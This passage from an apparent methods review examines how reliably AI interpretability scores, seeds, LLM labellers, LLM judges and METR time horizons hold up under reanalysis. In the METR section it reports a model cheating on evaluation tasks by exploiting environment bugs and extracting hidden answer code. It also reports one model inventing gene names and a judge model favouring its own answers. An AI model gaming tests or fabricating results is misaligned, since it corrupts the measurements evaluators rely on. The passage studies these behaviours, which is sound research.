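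The negative ICCs do not support Van der Ben and colleagues' conclusion that rankings were less consistent than chance. The version of the ICC they used for draws counts a shared shift as noise within each feature, so a large enough shift can make the ICC negative even if the features keep some of their order. Removing the shift, using the published means and standard deviations, raises the ICC for simulation from −0.021 to about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and from −0.049 to about 0.04 on Apertus-8B. The scores are still very unreliable after this correction.

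Subtracting each draw's average score also changes how one of the paper's examples looks. Feature 2208 of Pythia-160M received almost the same description in all five draws, something like "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177. After the subtraction, they are 0.05, 0.46, −0.02, −0.09 and −0.05. The second score is still far from the rest, but most of the variation was common to all features.

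The shift also matters for the paper's main conclusion, that the choices in the scoring procedure together account for more variance than the type of autoencoder does. That conclusion compares the combined effect of four sources of variance with the effect of one. Researchers usually compare types of autoencoder by their average scores, and averaging removes most of the noise in individual features but not a shared shift. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.756 for a standard autoencoder and 0.602 for a newer type called Matryoshka. This difference of 0.154 is much smaller than the difference of 0.646 between draws 2 and 4, so two laboratories that used different draws could easily disagree about which type is better. Using the same draw for both types might be safer, but only if the shift affects them equally.

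### Do the features differ enough to be told apart?

An ICC can be low because the scores are noisy or because the features have similar scores. The published numbers allow a rough separation of the two, since

noise variance = (1 − ICC) × total variance

The table applies this to Apertus-8B. "Spread" is the typical standard deviation across features within one condition, and "noise" is the standard deviation of one feature's score across conditions.

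| What changed | Detection: ICC | Spread | Noise | Simulation: ICC | Spread | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.926 | 0.157 | 0.043 | 0.930 | 0.451 | 0.12 |
| Explaining model | 0.846 | 0.053 | 0.021 | 0.435 | 0.213 | 0.16 |
| Draw of passages | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.047 | −0.049 | 0.282 | 0.35 |

For simulation, a new draw moved the scores about three times as much as a new wording did. The noise across draws is still about 0.28 after removing the shared shift, so the difference between the effects of draws and wording is real.

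A redraw moved detection scores by nearly the same amount as a paraphrase did (0.047 and 0.043). The ICC was much lower for the redraw (0.071, compared with 0.926 for the paraphrase), mainly because the features in the redraw experiment had such similar scores. The same is true of Pythia-160M, so the drop in its detection ICC from 0.82 for the paraphrase to 0.18 for the redraw exaggerates how much more a redraw changes the scores.

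The ICC could still be high when the spread was narrow. Features in the explaining-model experiment had equally similar detection scores, but the ICC was 0.846 because changing the explaining model added less than half as much noise as redrawing the passages did.

The differences in spread are themselves a problem. The spread within a single condition includes every source of variation, including which passages happened to be drawn, so it should have been about the same in all three experiments if they had scored similar features in the same way. The number of features does not explain the difference. The draw experiment covered only 159 features and the wording experiment 256, but the explaining-model experiment also covered 256 and had a narrow spread. An experiment that varied wording and passages for one fixed set of features would allow a fairer comparison.

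### A new text collection also brings new passages

Redrawing the passages could by itself explain why simulation scores did not agree across text collections. Changing the collection also changes the passages, and the ICC was near zero both across collections (0.028) and across draws from a single collection (−0.021). The disagreement across collections therefore doesn't show that the scores also lack analytic stability.

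The four collections were the Pile (a mixture of texts on which both autoencoders had trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may behave differently on code than on web text. One feature of Pythia-160M received descriptions about bacteria and diseases on three of the collections and about computer viruses on GitHub, and both descriptions may be right. However, the simulation rankings for the Pile and C4, which contain similar kinds of text, also shared no more top features than chance would produce. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the passages used.

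To separate the two effects, one would draw several samples from every collection and check whether scores differ more between collections than within them. Until someone does that, the simulation scores are only a partial example of a finding that survives changes of analysis and fails to repeat. They survived rewording, which is a mild change, and the scoring model stayed the same throughout.

### Retraining the autoencoder

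In all these experiments the features stayed the same. A stricter test of reliability is to train the autoencoder again. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data but from different random starting values learn different features. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, cites this result as a limit on using an autoencoder's features as a stand-in for the model.

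For example, suppose an autoencoder has room for one more feature, and the model's activations contain two concepts that are equally common and equally strong. Learning either concept reduces the error by the same amount, so the random start determines which one the autoencoder learns. Two autoencoders trained from different random starts can therefore reconstruct the activations equally well but have different lists of features.

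An analyst who studies only one autoencoder will not notice if retraining produces different features. She may describe its features with several language models, score the descriptions in several ways, and find that the results agree, because every analysis uses the same list of features. She can safely claim that this autoencoder has a feature for contracts, but the claim that the language model represents contracts as a separate feature is weaker if the feature disappears after retraining. That claim could still be true, since the second autoencoder may have had no room for the feature or may have divided legal text in another way.

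The share of features that survive retraining also depends on the matching rule. Suppose the best matches for five features have similarities of 0.95, 0.88, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.31, where 1 means the same direction. Three features count as shared with a cutoff of 0.7, but only one does with a cutoff of 0.9. The share can also be higher if several features may match the same feature from the other training run than if each match must be unique.

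Training several autoencoders and keeping only the features that recur would filter out features that depend on one random start. The remaining features would be more reliable but could still be wrong, because autoencoders of the same design may share a bias that makes them all learn the same misleading feature.

### Retraining the language model

Biderman and colleagues also observe that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether the same model trained from another seed would contain it. Few developers release versions of a model that differ only in seed, but the Pythia models are an exception. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) used nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

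The study looked for attention heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment (token). For a head h and a text of n tokens, the measure was

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives to the preceding token when processing token i. A head that always looks one token back scores 1. Trott computed this at 16 points during training, using ten English stories.

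In all four model sizes, such heads consistently emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

A researcher with only one of these models could easily have overestimated how general the heads' location was. The heads behaved almost identically across the ten stories, so tests on new text would have found them in the same layer every time, even though the layer varied across retrained models.

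When Trott divided a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, the findings about timing were qualitatively the same, but those about location were not. The timing findings therefore survived both repetition and the change of analysis, while the location findings survived neither. The study measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so it doesn't show that they have the same function in every model.

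The agreement in timing is also slightly less impressive than it looks. Growth curves from two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, but curves from different sizes averaged 0.95. Any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. The narrow range of steps in which the rise began is better evidence that the timing agrees.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can also give different results with different seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several models to reason in Greek. After comparing many training recipes, they decided to train one configuration of a Qwen model from Alibaba three times with different seeds. The seed changed only the data order and some starting values of the added weights. The test questions stayed the same, and the model always chose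 its most likely next token.

| Seed | Accuracy (%) | Logic score (%) | Answers without the requested final line | Median length of reasoning (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

The accuracies span 7.7 percentage points, more than any difference the researchers had measured between recipes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variance due to training as roughly twice the sampling variance, but this is not a ratio of variances. They compare the variation between seeds with a sampling error of plus or minus 3.4 points. If this is the usual 95% margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 points, about 2.5 times as large. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the seed standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

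Testing one trained model on more questions would not reduce this variation. To detect a difference Δ between two recipes with 90% power at the 5% level, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that each recipe needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4/Δ)²

training runs. A difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per recipe, and one of 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither, although one difference between recipes, of 6.9 points, did hold up across 15 separately trained models.

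Other results repeated much better. With every seed, the model reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the length of its reasoning varied little. The length is better evidence of reliability because the Greek result was at its maximum of 100% and could not vary upward.

The recipes and datasets in this study were training choices, and changing them produces a different model to measure. The study therefore doesn't prove that seeds can matter more than analysis choices. Scoring choices also mattered. The Greek Qwen model that the researchers released had an accuracy of 83.3% in mathematics, compared with 92.9% for the original. Among answers that ended with the requested line, the figures were 95.8% and 96.0%. The gap shrank from 9.6 points to 0.2, a larger change than the one between seeds. Leaving out badly formatted answers arguably changes the question, but it shows that the accuracy depended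 on the analysis.

### Identical settings and different arithmetic

Two runs with the same seed, data and code can give different results because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up. Real machines keep more digits, but a language model adds up enormous numbers of terms. Graphics processors split these sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on the chip, the software version and how many inputs they process together.

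Such differences usually affect only the last digits, but they matter when a later step amplifies them. An edge with a score just above a cutoff may drop out of a circuit. Or, when two words are almost equally likely to come next, the model may pick a different one and continue from there, and the two answers may have little in common after that. Rounding may have been why Bayat Makou and colleagues got slightly different circuits when they reran their circuit search with identical seeds.

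Repeating the whole computation on other hardware would reveal whether a finding depends on rounding errors. Changing only the analysis will not, because the saved activations or answers contain the same errors however the analyst processes them.

### Varying both at once

To show that a finding survives changes of analysis but fails to repeat, a study has to vary the analysis, repeat the experiment, and report the effect of each separately. Many experiments do only one of these thoroughly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models and tested methods for detecting when an experiment had produced the right answer through such a pathway. In one test on GPT-2 small, four variants of their method scored 0.82 or 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result looks very stable across analyses, although some agreement was to be expected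 because the pathways in that test were the easiest kind to detect. All the GPT-2 experiments used the same seed, while the larger models had three, so the agreement between variants does not show whether another seed would give the same scores.

When researchers have varied repetitions and analysis choices in combination, as in Reiter and colleagues' labelling experiment and Mahale's grid of circuits, the choices seem to have mattered more, although the evidence from Mahale's grid is indirect. The opposite pattern, in which results vary more across repetitions than across analysis choices, is less well documented. The simulation scores are the nearest example, but those experiments varied the wording, explaining model and passages one at a time.

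The same setup could test this properly. Five draws of passages, two explaining models and four wordings of each description would give every feature 40 simulation scores. These form 20 pairs, each with one score from each explaining model for the same draw and wording number. If the scores within every pair agreed, but the five draws disagreed under every explaining model and wording, the scores would be stable over those analysis choices and unreliable across draws. If the explaining models agreed on some draws but not on others, explaining model and draw would interact, and neither property could be judged from the averages alone.

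## How do the two failures appear in evaluations of language models?

Reiter and colleagues have already applied the crossed design suggested for simulation scores to labels. They ran their seven models three times under each of twelve task designs, always on the same 3,000 tweets. Each task design combined three choices. The model labelled offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, in one request with offensive language first, or in one request with hate speech first. It received the tweets singly or in batches of six. It returned labels alone, or labels with a confidence score from 0 to 100%. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same, so the designs differ in layout and not in what the model was told to look for.

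### What the two kappas compare

The median kappas of 0.91 between runs and 0.76 between designs cover models that vary a good deal. The table gives the average for each:

| Model | Between runs | Between designs | With the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
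| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Reiter and colleagues took the majority label over three runs before they compared designs, which reduces disagreement caused by random errors. Suppose half of all tweets are offensive and each run mislabels 10% of tweets at random. Two runs of the same design then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of tweets, which gives a kappa of 0.64. Comparing one run each of two designs that behave identically would also give 0.64, and an analyst might attribute the disagreement to the design. The majority label of three runs is wrong on only 2.8% of tweets, so comparing majority labels raises the kappa to 0.89.

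The two medians are therefore not directly comparable, because 0.91 is for single runs and 0.76 is for majorities. The size of the mismatch depends on how the random errors are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the tweets, as in the example, a kappa of 0.91 between single runs corresponds to about 0.99 between majorities. If they come from a few tweets on which the model's answer is effectively random, kappa between majorities is still 0.91. The change of design thus lowered kappa by at least about 0.15, and possibly by more than 0.2.

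The formulas also differ, but this matters less. Unlike Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, which is used between runs, pools the labels to compute chance agreement. If one design labels 70% of tweets offensive, another labels 80% offensive, and they agree on 90% of tweets, Cohen's kappa is 0.737 and the pooled version is 0.733.

Llama 3.1 8B is the exception in the table. By the same reasoning, its kappa of 0.46 between runs corresponds to between 0.46 and 0.74 for majorities. Random variation could therefore explain much, though probably not all, of its disagreement between designs. Anyone using this model's labels for single tweets would first have to deal with its unreliable runs.

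### Why the percentages move so much

The estimated share of offensive tweets became far less certain, even though the fall in kappa from 0.91 to 0.76 looks moderate. The table adds one source of variation at a time. Margins are half-widths of 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Sources included | Offensive language: margin | Design effect | Hate speech: margin | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
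| Sampling of tweets | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 1.00 |
| + runs | 1.6 | 1.23 | 1.8 | 1.19 |
| + task design | 11.1 | 57.7 | 11.4 | 45.5 |
| + model | 12.8 | 76.7 | 17.7 | 110.6 |

Random changes between runs go in both directions and largely cancel over 3,000 tweets, but a change in design can shift many labels in the same direction. If 10% of all labels change from "offensive" to "not offensive", the estimated share of offensive tweets falls by ten points, whereas it stays the same if half of the changes go each way. Averaged over the models, presenting tweets in batches lowered this share by 5.9 points, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points.

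The *design effect* in the table is a statistic from survey research:

design effect = (total variance) / (variance from sampling alone)

A design effect of 76.7 means that the estimate from 3,000 tweets is as uncertain as one from a random sample of 39 tweets (3,000/76.7) with no other source of error. But the design effect depends on the size of the dataset, because more tweets reduce the sampling variance in the denominator but not the variance from designs and models. With the same variance components, it would be about 8 for 300 tweets and about 750 for 30,000, although the labelling procedure would be no better or worse. The margins are easier to interpret and compare between studies.

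For hate speech, the choice of model contributed more variance than the choice of design. On average, GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.8%. Across all 84 combinations of model and design, the share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

### Are people less sensitive to the design?

Reiter and colleagues compared the models with people, using 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets. The ratings came from an earlier experiment with five versions of the labelling task. The comparison covers only the six designs that did not ask the models for confidence, because none of the human versions asked for it. On offensive language, the standard deviation between designs was 4.6 points for the models and 3.3 for people. On hate speech, it was 5.1 for the models and 2.7 for people.

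Llama 3.1 8B seems to account for the difference on offensive language. Batching lowered the share of tweets it labeled offensive by 20 points, while no other model's share changed by more than 6. A rough calculation for the other six models gives a standard deviation below 3 points, slightly less than for people. It uses the published effects of each choice and ignores interactions between choices. On hate speech, the same calculation gives about 4 points, so these six models still appear more sensitive than people. The human and machine versions of the task also differed, so both comparisons are approximate.

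An effect can also differ in direction between people and models. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but it raised the share that the models called offensive by 2.7 points when the question about offensive language came first. So a pilot study with human annotators would not have predicted how the models respond.

### Why confidence scores do not reveal the problem

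A model's stated confidence in its labels might help an analyst find the unstable ones. To test this, Reiter and colleagues grouped labels by stated confidence and measured the gap in each group between that confidence and the rate of agreement with the comparison labels. The average gap, called the *expected calibration error*, is 0 when the two match at every confidence level. For example, labels given with 90% confidence would agree with the comparison labels 90% of the time.

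| Comparison label | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same design | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Another design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| One human annotator | 0.218 | 0.163 |
| Majority of human annotators | 0.160 | 0.111 |

In these figures, confidence is closest to agreement with another design, although the paper describes it as closest to agreement with repeated runs. Confidence scores are still of some use for finding labels to recheck, because they tended to be lower for tweets whose labels changed between designs. In a random pair of one tweet whose label changed and one whose label did not, the tweet whose label changed had the lower confidence 68% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the label.

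Confidence scores still cannot replace a test of several designs, because good calibration does not limit how far the overall estimate can shift. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence, and its labels match those from another design on exactly 95% of tweets. If the remaining labels all change in the same direction, the estimate shifts by 5 points, more than three times the sampling margin. The scores also depend on the design. Presenting the same tweets in batches lowered average confidence in labels for offensive language by 6.6 points, and asking for a confidence score changed the labels.

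### Ten identical lists of genes

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of genes from a comparison of tumour and lymph node samples. For each gene, the table included an effect size (how much the gene's activity differed between the samples) and an adjusted p-value (lower when the statistical evidence is stronger). In one task, the models had to choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Each model's choices were identical across its ten runs.

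The models ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most likely next word or word fragment. Ten runs on the same table therefore repeat nearly the same computation, so perfect agreement among them is weak evidence of reliability.

Riasat also compared the lists of 20 genes that each model gave under two wordings of the request. The two lists shared 17 genes for GPT-5.2 (an overlap of 0.74), 3 for Gemini 3 (0.08) and all 20 for Claude Opus 4.5 (1.00). Two random lists of 20 from 127 genes would also share about three, so Gemini's lists were no more similar than expected by chance.

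The two prompts have different ranking criteria, although the paper treats Gemini's low overlap between them as sensitivity to minor wording changes. The first uses both effect size and adjusted p-value. The second ranks primarily by effect size and uses the p-value only for ties and near-ties. A careful human analyst might also produce different lists from the two prompts, so Gemini's low overlap could be correct behaviour. To test wording alone, one could compare the first prompt with another in the study that has the same criterion and differs only in a few rules about the output.

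Claude's perfect score has the opposite problem. In a related ranking task, none of the 20 gene names it returned in each run appeared in the table. In the borderline task, its list shared no genes with the reference list. If Claude also invented genes in the two wording tests, its answers could agree perfectly because they did not depend on the data.

The reference list also reflects an analysis choice, since it ranks genes by adjusted p-value alone. The prompt for the borderline task asked for both adjusted p-value and effect size. Gemini matched the list exactly, which suggests that Gemini ignored effect size or gave it little weight. GPT-5.2 shared only five genes with the list, but this may be partly because it followed the instruction to use both criteria.

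### Model judges

Researchers often use one language model to grade the answers of another. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, split the variance of a model's average grade into four parts. Suppose a benchmark has n scenarios, the model answers each one m times, and K judges from a panel of T grade every answer. Then

variance = (scenario variance)/n + (generation variance)/(nm) + (residual variance)/(nmK) + (judge variance)/K × (T − K)/(T − 1)

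Scenario variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions, generation variance from differences between repeated answers to the same question, and judge variance from differences in leniency between judges. The residual includes everything else, such as a judge being strict only on certain questions. The factor (T − K)/(T − 1) is 1 for one judge and 0 for the full panel, because the researchers want to estimate the panel's average.

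Five models answered the questions and also served as the judges. The table applies the formula to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks graded from 1 to 10, with one answer per task and one judge:

| Source | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.393 | 80 | 0.005 |
| Generation | 0.000 | 80 | 0.000 |
| Judge | 0.427 | 1 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 0.830 | 80 | 0.010 |

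The judge accounts for 97% of the total here, and for more than 94% with each of the other models. Its share is this large mainly because the benchmark averages over 80 questions but uses only one judge. The variance between judges is only slightly larger than the scenario variance. The estimated generation variance is zero, so generating more answers with the same judge would hardly have helped.

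The judge's large share of the variance is weaker evidence of unreliable rankings than it seems, because equal leniency towards every model is an absolute error and leaves their order unchanged. The study's second benchmark, MindEval, consists of simulated mental health conversations. With one judge, judge variance also made up at least 96% of the total on this benchmark, but four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order.

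Rankings change when a judge favours particular models. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 graded its own answers 0.47 points above those of Gemini 3 Flash, whereas the other four judges put Gemini ahead by 0.11 to 0.19. Four of the five models came first or tied for first under at least one judge. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges across the answers, which costs no more than using one judge throughout but cannot remove a bias that all the judges share. With five grades per question, the top model differed from the panel's choice in 51% of simulated evaluations with a single judge and in 20% with rotation.

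A judge's ratings can also vary with the wording of its instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges at temperature 0 with the original instructions and three slightly edited versions, which had typing errors, extra line breaks, or synonyms for five words. For each wording, the researchers estimated how much true quality varied among items with the same rating. They then divided the standard deviation of these estimates across wordings by their mean, and counted results up to 0.10 as consistent.

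For judges of images, the results ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so none was consistent by this standard. The same judges scored between 0.80 and 0.96 on a measure of how clearly they separated good items from bad ones, where 0.7 is the usual minimum. Choi and colleagues conclude that image judges order items reliably once the prompt is fixed, but are sensitive to its wording. The conclusion about reliable ordering is less secure, because the experiment did not repeat any of the four wordings and the statistical model estimates each item's quality from all of them together. The measure of consistency also misses some changes. If a typing error made a judge give every image one point less, the measure would not detect it, because images that shared a rating before would still share one.

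### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises what a model can do by its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR has models attempt about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and fits this curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

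Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual setup. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

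| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The rule can have such a large effect because the curve is so shallow that a moderate change in the success rate produces a very large change in the horizon. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a 16-hour task eight times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and four attempts at cheating. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the analyst discards those attempts, and 75% if cheating counts as success. If this were the only task and β were 0.6, about the value implied by METR's published results for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon would be 2.6, 16 or 100 hours, respectively.

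METR computes its intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. The intervals therefore cover variation between runs and the limited sample of tasks, but each assumes a single scoring rule. The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates, and the second excludes 11.3 hours. The second is also extremely wide, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. The scoring rules may also measure different things.

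### Modelling choices that stay inside the interval

Choices about the statistical model had smaller effects in a post from March, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. METR (2026) reanalysed its existing data in many ways and found that reasonable choices generally stayed within the published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks:

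| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Correcting for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |

Either change alone keeps the result within a factor of two of the standard one, but both together move it slightly outside that range. Intervals that cover each change on its own may therefore fail to cover a combination. The correction for errors is itself very uncertain, because it adds artificial noise to the task lengths and extrapolates back to the case with no noise.

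The result for non-public tasks depends partly on which tasks were sampled. Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public tasks about optimising AI research code, including one where it always succeeded and its predecessor always failed. METR suspects that a few tasks caused most of the 40% drop, and its intervals already allow for such variation.

Other results depend on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though its performance in the changed data was strictly better. The original curve was shallow because of occasional failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve predicts more success on very long tasks. Without those failures, a steeper curve fitted best. Using alternative curves changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5.

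The standard curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The more flexible estimates also predicted held-out data better.

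Most of the changes METR tried lowered the horizons of recent models, which might suggest that the standard figures are too high. But in a November forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included people's failed attempts when estimating how long tasks take, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

In that reanalysis, the doubling time of the horizons was steadier than the horizons themselves, changing by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense if an error multiplies all horizons by a similar factor, because doubling times depend only on the ratios between them. Changing how cheating is scored, however, could alter the trend as well as the horizons, because it matters most for models that cheat a lot. A new rule could raise the latest model's horizon many times over and leave older ones almost unchanged.

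METR has since revised its tests and published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make the horizons of strong models depend less on the shape of the curve. Open-ended tasks bring back the problem of judges. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs, so the results depend on the researchers' standards.

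### One model and two harnesses

A model is evaluated using a *harness*, the software that presents the task, passes on the model's actions and manages what the model remembers. The choice of harness can affect the result. For example, METR believes that the prompts in a harness can influence how often a model cheats.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of puzzles with the benchmark's standard harness and 90% with a harness its developer designed. The 60% is the better figure for comparing models from different companies if every model used the standard harness. Someone who wants to know what the model can do with its developer's tools has reason to look at the 90%.

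### When repeated runs are the larger problem

Sometimes a single run is too noisy to be worth analysing in several ways. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked GPT-4o 41 data science questions from university courses, running each question 100 times at temperature 1. Each response received up to three points, one each for completing the task, giving the right answer and producing code that runs.

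Instability here is the standard deviation of these scores, scaled so that the maximum is 1. It reached 0.99 for data visualisation questions of medium difficulty and 1.00 for hard questions on supervised learning, where the task is to predict outcomes from labelled examples. A value of 1 means that about half of the responses got full marks and half got none. An analyst can therefore learn very little from a single run on those questions, however carefully they score it.

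The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how many questions are like this. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, independently in each run, then

variance of the benchmark score = (sum of p(1 − p) over all questions) / n²

where n is the number of questions. If all 41 questions were coin tosses, the score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points. The difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of 11 points, so one run of each could easily put them in the wrong order. If a model instead always solved half of the questions and never solved the rest, it would also average about 50%, but its score would be the same in every run. The average alone cannot distinguish these cases.

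Ni and colleagues did not also vary how they scored the repeated runs, so they have not shown that runs mattered more than analysis choices would have. GPT-4o is also an old model. In the judging study, generation variance was lower for stronger models and zero for two of them, although that study used conversations rather than programming tasks. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the standard error of its estimated success rate is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 25 points with four.

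## Which analysis choices are defensible, and when is disagreement not an error?

To test analytic stability, a researcher needs a list of analysis choices that all address her question. If a competent colleague would reject some of them, or if some address a different question, the results may disagree even though nothing is wrong with the finding. Social scientists have argued about such lists for years, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

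### Where multiverse analysis comes from

In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn coined the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data. They worried about undisclosed flexibility. If a researcher runs ten independent tests for an effect that does not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ten analyses of a single dataset are correlated, so the true figure would usually be lower, but a reader who sees only the successful analysis will still think it is 5%. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken added in 2013 that a single test can have the same problem if the researcher would have chosen a different test had the data looked different.

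Simmons and colleagues proposed six rules for authors, most of them about disclosure. Others recommended preregistration, where researchers publish their plan before they analyse the data. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, endorse both but point out that the reader still sees results from only one set of analysis choices. Preregistering a choice of ablation does not make that choice less arbitrary.

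In *multiverse analysis*, as Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced it in 2016, the analyst repeats one analysis on every dataset that results from reasonable ways of processing the raw data. The term now also covers choices other than data processing. As Linde and colleagues describe it, the analyst lists the decisions that could vary, finds legitimate alternatives for each, discards combinations that make no sense, and runs the rest.

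In 2020 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published a related method, the *specification curve*. It plots the estimates from all specifications in order of size, above a chart showing which choices produced each one. Readers can then see which choices go with high or low estimates. A joint test evaluates all the specifications together. When they applied the method to a much-discussed claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more damage, other reasonable specifications did not support it.

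### Many teams with the same data

A multiverse contains only the choices its author thought of. *Many-analyst studies* instead give the same data and question to independent teams and let each team choose its own analysis. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference.

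The split between twenty and nine is a poor measure of how much the teams disagreed. Two teams with nearly identical estimates of 0.20 and 0.19, and the same standard error of 0.10, would land on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold. The range of odds ratios is better evidence of real disagreement, but part of that range may come from teams estimating different things. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, give the example of effects estimated with and without holding other variables constant.

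In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams analysed a question about immigration policy. The organisers tried to trace the differences between results to identifiable features. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that these features explained 2.6% of the variance and that 95.2% remained unexplained.

Albert Menkveld and colleagues call the spread between analysts a *non-standard error* and treat it as an extra component of uncertainty. It corresponds to the choice standard deviation in the circuit example, with teams in place of ablations. When all teams analyse the same data, an unlucky sample shifts their estimates in roughly the same direction, so sampling error explains little of the spread between them. No team's ordinary standard error includes that spread.

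### Which choices are equivalent?

Steegen and colleagues wanted a multiverse to contain arbitrary choices, while Simonsohn and colleagues wanted reasonable ones. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) argues that neither group explained in much detail how to recognise such choices. Del Giudice and Gangestad start from three ways two options can differ before anyone looks at the results. One option may measure the concept better, the options may estimate different effects, or they may estimate the same effect with different precision, for example because one discards half the data.

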